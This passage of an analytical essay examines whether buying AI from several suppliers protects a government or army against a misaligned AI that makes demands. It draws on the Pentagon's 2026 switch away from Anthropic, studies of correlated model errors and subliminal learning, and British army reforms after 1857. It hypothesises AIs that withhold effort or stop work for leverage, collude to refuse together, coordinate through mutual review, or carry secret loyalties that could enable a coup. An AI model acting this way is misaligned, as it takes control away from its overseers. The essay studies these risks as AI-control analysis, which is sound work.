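Connections to other software matter as much as the quality of the model, because an excellent model that officers can reach only through a chat window is a poor substitute for one built into their tools. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's Claude. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, which offered no way to build agents or use the AI inside an inbox.

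### What the second supplier costs

Integrating and testing Y takes engineers who could have been improving A's use of X. In manufacturing, splitting an order also raises the cost of each unit. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a defence buyer whose first producer's costs fall with practice. After an initial contract, a second producer bids against the first for the remaining production. The bidding creates competition, but some of the work may go to a producer with less experience.

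Suppose each doubling of a factory's total output cuts its unit cost by 20 per cent. If two factories split an order evenly, each makes half as much as a single factory would, so their last units cost 25 per cent more. AI developers have many other customers, so splitting one army's work between them barely affects their volume. But the army's officers would get less practice in spotting each model's typical mistakes.

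A second supplier also creates another way for secrets to leak. If each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, and the risks are independent, using two suppliers raises A's risk to nearly 10 per cent. If Y is misaligned, it would gain access to A's plans, which it may have wanted all along.

In a close contest, even a small loss of efficiency matters. Suppose multi-sourcing makes A 2 per cent weaker, and B relies on one equally good AI. In the standard contest formula, A's position falls from 50 to 47.5 if the exponent r is 5, and to 45 if r is 10. With r at 5, the precaution is still worthwhile if it saves A 9. But a government that expects no demands from its AI will see only the loss of efficiency. If B takes the same precaution, neither side's position falls.

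### Why chip makers invited competitors

Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, show why a monopolist may gain by giving its customers a second source. As in the earlier hold-up example, a buyer that expects the seller to demand 20 later won't spend 25 to build around a product worth 40. If the seller has licensed a competitor, that later demand falls to zero, and the buyer will pay up to 15 at the start. Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, makes a similar argument about quality. Buyers may not believe a monopolist's promise to provide good service after they come to depend on it, but competition between licensees makes the promise believable.

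IBM wanted this protection when it chose Intel's 8088 processor for its first personal computer, launched in 1981. Intel licensed its rival AMD to make the chip, and in 1982 the two companies agreed to exchange technology for ten years. AMD also made the next important processor, the 286. But Intel refused to hand over the design of the 386, which it introduced in 1985, and AMD did not sell its own version until 1991. By then a great deal of software ran only on this family of chips.

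A licence for one generation therefore did not guarantee a second source for the next. This would be a bigger problem with AI, where a leading model can fall behind within months. A faction is safer if its second supplier can develop its own models than if it is only licensed to run another company's.

The comparison also fails if the AI itself is making demands. IBM wanted AMD to make the same chip. A second company running X's weights would protect A if X's developer refused to supply A, but A would still be dealing with X. To replace a misaligned X, A needs a different model, which will be harder to swap in because it behaves differently.

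### Forethought's proposal for governments

The research organisation Forethought recommends multi-sourcing for a different reason. Its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could replace both. The report proposes that governments buy AI for critical systems, especially military ones, from multiple independent providers.

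Buying from several providers would help most against secret loyalties. A company's chief executive could direct its AIs to build successors that secretly serve the executive, and those successors could pass the loyalty on until it reached military systems. If an army bought all its AI from that company, the secret loyalty could compromise the whole force. If it bought from several independent providers, the plotters would have to corrupt each one.

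The protection is incomplete. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so controlling one supplier's share of the army might be enough. Having many suppliers also offers no protection if all their systems obey the same head of state. Forethought's report therefore adds that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

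### Four contracts and one model

By July 2025, the Pentagon was buying from several AI developers, at least on paper. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each had an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close relationships between the military and all four, based on records The Intercept sued to obtain.

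Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that relying solely on one model had been a mistake. Vincent reports that he said it would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because the leading model changes every month or even every week. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and was defending the decision to replace it, but the slow switch supports his point.

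In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against vendor lock-in. Its memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, called for contract terms on matters such as data portability and the transfer of knowledge to a new supplier. But it excluded national security systems, such as the classified networks where the Pentagon was using Claude.

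### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not reliably carry out such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

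On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

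After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth allowed six months to switch to another provider.

OpenAI announced within hours that it would supply ChatGPT for classified military work. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had also asked for limits on fully autonomous weapons and on surveillance within the United States, but it had to revise the agreement afterwards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

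Installing the replacements took much longer than announcing one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, and another official said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition.

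By 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved. The Pentagon had finished switching Maven, its system for analysing intelligence, to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok months earlier. Michael said users preferred the new ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, though he had a strong incentive to present the change as a success. In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, Prensa Libre, 2026). The whole switch had taken just over seven months.

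The legal dispute continues because the Pentagon acted under two laws, and the courts have reached different conclusions. On 27 August, the court in California ruled that the measures it reviewed were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude under the other law, by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case.

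### From a developer's terms to an AI's demands

The leverage in this dispute belonged to Anthropic, and Claude made no demands of its own. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. It could only refuse new terms or withhold future models. An AI doing the work, by contrast, could reduce its effort at any time.

The Pentagon could not switch suppliers as quickly as Hegseth's claim to have many others suggested. It kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban, and told the company they were "very close" to a deal. In August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos. But even a slow switch limited what Anthropic could get. The Pentagon preferred seven months of disruption to accepting Anthropic's two restrictions, so the company lost the contract and did not win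 the restrictions.

A misaligned AI might not allow such an orderly change. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it installed the replacements, and it required Anthropic to keep providing the model for up to six months. If an AI stopped work on the first day, the same delay would leave a gap in service. In the earlier example of a year-long war, A would lose about 23 of the 40 at stake during a seven-month gap, and X would get nearly 12 from an equal bargain.

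The Pentagon also tried to weaken Anthropic's outside option by barring contractors from dealing with the company, which threatened income unrelated to the Pentagon's own contract. Anthropic told the court in Washington that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Governments can pressure a company this way, but the threat would matter less to an AI that doesn't care about money.

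When a government has several AI suppliers, each has less power to insist on its terms, including terms that protect the public. Forethought wants governments to have multiple providers, but it also wants developers' contracts with governments to include rules against helping with coups. A government with several suppliers can drop the one that insists on such a rule. The two proposals work together only if the law imposes the rule on every supplier, or if the suppliers insist on it separately. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI still took the work.

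### Whether the suppliers are really independent

A second supplier protects A only if it is likely to keep working when the first one refuses. Let q be the chance that Y refuses when X does, and suppose B keeps its own AI. If Y is as good as X and makes no demands when it is available, A's expected loss from turning X down is 40q, so that is the most X can demand. This limit is 0 if q is zero, 10 if q is one quarter, and 40 if Y always refuses when X does.

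Different brand names don't guarantee a low q. Defence contractors had built Claude into their own products to varying degrees, so an agency could have bought from several contractors and still depended on Anthropic. Homeland Security faced the same problem when it tried to find every product that used DeepSeek's models. Suppliers with different models may also share a data centre, as the failure in Memphis suggested.

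Two models can also be related through their training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences, which contained no reference to owls, came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. Two products built on the same open-weight model could therefore share hidden preferences even if different companies had adapted them. A model trained on an unrelated model's outputs seems less likely to pick up hidden preferences, though it can still copy habits visible in the text.

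Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong, so that models don't count as similar merely because both are accurate. On one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

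The errors of more accurate models were more closely correlated, even across companies, so a faction that hires the two best models may be choosing an unusually similar pair. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. In the same study, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, which makes it risky to have one AI review another's work.

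Suppose X makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 plans and Y reviews them. If Y misses one mistake in ten, 1 plan in 100 goes ahead with a serious mistake. If Y shares half of X's blind spots and misses five in ten, 5 plans in 100 do.

Some of the correlation may come from flaws in the test. A badly written question can lead almost anyone to the same wrong answer, and a mistake in the answer key can make two models look wrong when both gave the same correct answer. Agreement on exam questions is only weak evidence that two AIs would make the same demands of an army. A faction could learn more by giving both models its own planning problems, comparing their mistakes, and testing whether each would take over work that the other had refused.

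A may do better with a slightly weaker second supplier if that supplier is less likely to refuse when X does. Suppose Y is as good as X but has a 50 per cent chance of refusing whenever X does. With Y as the substitute, X can demand 0.5 × 40, or 20. Z would leave A 5 worse off than X would, but has only a 10 per cent chance of refusing when X does. With Z as the substitute, A's expected loss from turning X down is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5, or 8.5, so X's leverage falls by more than half.

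### Several suppliers can still form an alliance

Different training doesn't protect A if X and Y agree to refuse together, because the agreement itself raises q to 1. The pricing experiments give little reason to expect that using different developers will prevent such an agreement. More suppliers make an alliance harder to sustain, but each AI added to A's reserve might also join the alliance.

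Multi-sourcing can even help the AIs coordinate. If X and Y serve opposite sides of a war, a front line and two sets of security rules separate them. But if A hires both and has them check each other's plans, they can communicate every day. If B hires the same pair, each AI can also see more of what the other receives from both factions, so it can more easily detect cheating on an agreement between them.

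A could limit this contact by having each AI work from the same original documents and send its answer to a human officer without seeing the other AI's answer. It could also keep the logs where neither AI can change them. But this would slow the work and make it harder for one AI to take over a task from the other halfway through. Governments that depended on soldiers they did not trust faced a similar problem, since regiments that were used to working together could also rebel together.

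## The Indian army after the 1857 rebellion

After the 1857 rebellion, Britain had to reorganise an Indian army that it needed but did not trust. The East India Company, a British trading company that had conquered much of India, had ruled through three armies, based in Bengal, Madras and Bombay. Most of the soldiers were Indians under British officers, and part of their job was to keep other Indians under foreign rule. After most of the Bengal army rebelled, the British set out to ensure that the troops who replaced it could never act together. A faction that buys AI systems from several suppliers has a similar aim.

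*The Bengal army and the outbreak of the Indian mutiny* (David, 2001) accounts for about 82,000 of Bengal's Indian soldiers at the end of 1857. About 44,000 had mutinied, the British had disarmed or disbanded another 30,000, and only about 8,000 had stayed loyal. The Madras army remained almost entirely loyal, and the Bombay army's worst mutiny involved a single regiment, at Kolhapur.

### Why one army rebelled and two did not

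The three armies had little to do with one another. *The Armies of India* (MacMunn, 1911) describes how they grew from small garrisons separated by long distances and hostile territory, and came to be organised differently. Within the Bengal army, by contrast, regiments wrote to one another in early 1857 and agreed to refuse new rifle cartridges. Soldiers had to bite the cartridges open and believed the grease on them contained cow and pig fat, which would have offended both Hindus and Muslims.

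However, a separate organisation was not enough to keep a force loyal. The Maharaja of Gwalior had his own contingent. *Indian Polity*, by Chesney, explains that Indian states paid for such forces and that European officers commanded the largest of them. Most of Gwalior's worst affected troops came from the same part of northern India as the Bengal infantry, and nearly the whole contingent mutinied in June 1857. This suggests that a shared home region could matter more than a separate command.

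The Bengal infantry recruited heavily among high-caste Hindus from Oudh and nearby provinces. David argues that the bond between them made a general mutiny possible. The Bombay army mixed castes within each regiment. The Spectator's *The Indian Army Report*, published in May 1859, praised this "Bombay system" and noted that Bombay's commander had been about to copy Bengal when the revolt began.

David thinks the main cause of the rebellion was the Bengal army's conditions of service, including poor pay, slow promotion and distant officers. Soldiers in India had traditionally been free to leave one ruler for another, much as Italian captains were. By 1857 the Company had defeated or subdued nearly all the other employers, so soldiers who wanted a better employer had to destroy British power first. Many mutinous regiments kept their ranks and discipline and offered their services to Indian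 rulers.

At Gwalior, the mutineers demanded that the Maharaja lead them against the British at Agra or pay them at least 1.2 million rupees. They settled for three months' pay and a promise of employment. The Maharaja kept them waiting for four months, until the British had retaken Delhi, by playing one group off against another.

The evidence on officers is weaker. At Cawnpore, the commander of the most disaffected infantry regiment had known his men for only two years, while the commander of the least disaffected had served with his regiment for twenty. But both regiments mutinied, and a cavalry regiment there rebelled under a commander its men seem to have liked.

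Several Indian historians disagree with David's emphasis on working conditions. V. D. Savarkar, a revolutionary writing in 1909, saw the rebellion as a popular war of independence. R. C. Majumdar thought the soldiers mainly feared that the British meant to convert them to Christianity. S. N. Sen also considered religion the main cause, but he thought mutiny was "inherent in the constitution of the empire" because soldiers paid to hold down their own country would turn against that role sooner or later.

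The Bengal army differed from the Madras and Bombay armies in recruitment, discipline and officers, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. The separation between the armies probably does more to explain why the revolt did not spread south than why it began.

### The Peel Commission

In July 1858 the British government appointed a royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the Secretary of State for War, to plan a new army. All its members were British, and most were generals. The Crown took over the government of India from the Company in August, and the commission reported in March 1859.

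The commission recommended keeping about 80,000 European troops in India, with 50,000 in Bengal and 15,000 each in Madras and Bombay. Indian soldiers were to outnumber them by no more than two to one in Bengal and three to one elsewhere, which allowed for about 190,000 Indians. Before the revolt there had been about 43,000 Europeans and, according to a minister's figures in Hansard, 265,000 Indians, or roughly six Indians to each European. The rebels in Delhi had 33 guns by August 1857, and the commission also wanted the artillery to be mainly European.

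At least one rebel leader, Nana Sahib at Cawnpore, seems to have considered the balance of numbers. According to a British officer, an adviser told him that Europeans were barely a quarter as numerous as the Indian army and would be powerless once it mutinied.

Some witnesses wanted groups of Indian soldiers to counterbalance one another. A committee of senior officials in the Punjab proposed balancing the northern Indians who had dominated the Bengal army with Punjabis, Gurkhas from Nepal, Christians and several peoples whom the army had rarely recruited. It also wanted to keep castes separate. General Hearsey wanted to stop recruiting Brahmins and Muslims from the rebellious region. Other officers preferred to recruit from all sections of society and judge soldiers by ability. As a compromise, the commission recommended that the army recruit from many groups and normally mix them within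 each regiment.

Some Indians also saw merit in counterweights. Writing soon after the revolt, a Muslim official in British service cited the eighteenth-century Persian ruler Nadir Shah, who kept Persian and Afghan armies of equal strength so that each could put down a rising by the other. He thought Hindus and Muslims in the Company's regiments had come to see one another as brothers, and that Muslims in separate regiments might have accepted the cartridges. But he also blamed the British for provoking the revolt by putting soldiers at Meerut in irons for refusing the cartridges.

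### Mixed regiments or separate ones

The government gave up nearly all its Indian artillery, keeping only a few batteries, including mountain guns, in the Punjab force and the Hyderabad Contingent. It also stationed one European regiment with every two Indian ones, so that no major station was without European troops.

Officials found it harder to agree on how to divide the Indian soldiers. Sir Hugh Rose, the Commander-in-Chief in India, wanted no caste or sect to make up more than a quarter of a regiment, except in Sikh and Gurkha units. Sir Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, also favoured mixed regiments, but wanted each to recruit from its own district so that they would differ from one another. He wrote in 1861 that if one regiment mutinied, he wanted the next to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it".

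In 1862 the government divided Bengal's infantry among four systems:

| System | Regiments | Who served together |
|---|---|---|
| Single class | 6 | One group, such as Gurkhas |
| District | 11 | Recruits from a particular area |
| General mixture | 15 | Several groups throughout the regiment, none above half |
| Class company | 16 | A different group in each company |

"Class" here meant a community defined by caste, religion or region. Commanders of the mixed regiments reported that men who served together for years stopped caring about their differences and became loyal to the regiment. The government thought this unity increased the risk of joint mutiny, so it abolished the general mixture in Bengal in 1883. By 1899, 42 of Bengal's 64 infantry regiments each drew on a single class, and the other 22 kept each class in its own company.

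Mixing and separating classes thus protect against different dangers. Mixing breaks up the ties recruits bring, but shared work creates new ones. A single-class regiment keeps its old ties and may mutiny as a body, though neighbouring regiments have less reason to follow.

The Eden Commission, led by the colonial administrator Sir Ashley Eden, reviewed the army's organisation and cost in 1879, when the government was maintaining three separate armies at considerable expense. The commission recommended uniting them, but the government did not do so until 1895, and even then it divided the force into four regional commands. In 1883, according to Hansard, an MP was still asking whether the government would publish the report and whether the commission had recommended ending the separate Madras and Bombay staffs.

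### What later unrest shows

No mutiny on the scale of 1857 happened again. David counts 20 mutinies between 1858 and 1947, none of them before 1886 and half of them during the world wars. Of the 15 between the 1880s and the 1930s, the largest involved one regiment. Most were peaceful protests about issues like pay and promotion. The exception was at Singapore in 1915, when four companies of the 5th Light Infantry attacked their officers.

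This record fits the theory that the controls worked, but the British had also removed some of the army's grievances. They replaced promotion by seniority with promotion by merit, chose European officers more carefully and let Indian officers command companies. Senior Indian infantry officers could now earn 100 rupees a month instead of 67. Such officers had helped lead many of the 1857 mutinies, so this may have won over some of the men best able to organise another.

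Ordinary infantrymen gained much less. Their basic pay stayed at seven rupees a month until 1895, while the cost of a soldier's usual food, firewood and tobacco rose from about half of that pay in 1848 to two thirds in 1875. By the late 1870s most regiments were short of men, which suggests that many potential recruits chose other work. Better pay therefore can't explain why the ranks stayed quiet in those years, although fairer promotion and better officers might.

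The greatest breach of loyalty came in the Second World War, when thousands of Indian soldiers whom Japan had captured at Singapore joined Subhas Chandra Bose's Indian National Army to fight the British. They were prisoners beyond British control, so their choice is weak evidence of how the army would have behaved at home. In 1947, when Britain left and divided India, the army came under severe strain but did not collapse. In *The Indian Army and the End of the Raj*, Marston credits the army's professionalism.

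### What the policy cost

Lord Stanley, who had served on the Peel Commission, said in a debate in July 1859 that one European soldier cost as much as eight Indian soldiers (Hansard). On that estimate, the proposed army would have cost about 36 per cent more than the one before the revolt, despite having 12 per cent fewer men. Europeans would have made up less than a third of the soldiers but more than three quarters of the cost.

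India paid for this. The MP Charles Buxton warned in the same debate that the plan would crush cultivators who already paid too much tax, and halt public works. He also cited an estimate that nearly 6,000 of the 80,000 Europeans would die each year. He complained that the commission had given no reasons for its figure, and that two thirds of the witnesses who gave a number for Bengal had wanted fewer Europeans there. Stanley replied that no one could calculate the right number exactly, and agreed that the government might have to accept a smaller force for financial reasons.

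The effect on military quality is harder to judge. Lord Napier, the Commander-in-Chief in 1875, called the new regiments far better drilled and more obedient than the old ones, but he was praising an army he led. The government also held back Indian talent. It gave no Indian a direct commission in the Bengal infantry until 1873 and granted only 35 in the following twelve years. William Denison, the governor of Madras, openly feared that Indian officers with experience and confidence in command would be "more dangerous than useful".

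The policy also gave the state a reason to preserve social divisions. By the end of the century, officials were sorting recruits by caste, religion and region, and had moved most of the Bengal army's recruitment from Oudh to the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier. MacMunn, a British officer, presented the grouping of men by "race and sept and clan" as a way to make them better soldiers. In *Thoughts on Pakistan*, B. R. Ambedkar, who later led the drafting of independent India's constitution, describes how the army became "Punjabized" and how men from the north-west gained secure careers that were closed to other Indians.

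Ambedkar also quotes General Mansfield as saying that Sikhs joined the British in 1857 because they hated the Bengal army, not because they loved the British. Such hostility already existed, but the British rewarded it and then built an army that depended on it. This policy's contribution to the wider conflicts that led to partition is hard to separate from the effects of politics and religion. Even without that larger harm, the British treated friendship between Indian soldiers as a threat.

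### Separation and the reserve

The British separated Indian soldiers so that a refusal by one group would be less likely to spread, and they kept a reserve of European troops and artillery under direct control in case it spread anyway.

Better separation and a reserve can reduce a ruler's expected loss by the same amount. As with AI suppliers, one unit's refusal does no harm if the others take over. Suppose a general refusal would cause a loss of 40, and there is a 50 per cent chance that one refusal will spread. The expected loss is then 20. Better separation that cuts this chance to 25 per cent reduces the expected loss to 10. A reserve that halves the damage from a general refusal also reduces it to 10, even if the chance stays at 50 per cent.

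The Indian record gives some reason to think the reserve mattered at least as much. The government kept changing how it divided Indian soldiers, and until 1883 it used four systems at once, yet no mutinies occurred under any of them in those years. The large European force and its near monopoly of artillery lasted throughout. Hansard (1930) records that the army in India still had one British soldier for every 2.4 Indians that year, though the government said it no longer set the proportion by numbers alone. The evidence is not decisive, because the three armies also stayed separate until 1895.

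Buxton doubted that a reserve could prevent mutiny, since regiments in 1857 had rebelled even where they faced certain destruction. But a reserve can limit a revolt without preventing every outbreak, and it may discourage those waiting to see who will win. According to the British agent at his court, the Maharaja of Gwalior held back partly because he expected the British to prevail.

For a faction that depends on AI systems it doesn't trust, the equivalent of the European troops in India would be people who can still do essential work without AI, a simpler system it has good reason to trust, and direct control over its most dangerous weapons. Another untrusted AI would not work as a reserve, because it might join the first in refusing. Like the European troops, the reserve would probably be expensive for the everyday work it did. Britain could charge that expense to people who had no say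 in it, but a faction would have to pay it while competing with a rival that might not have the same expense.
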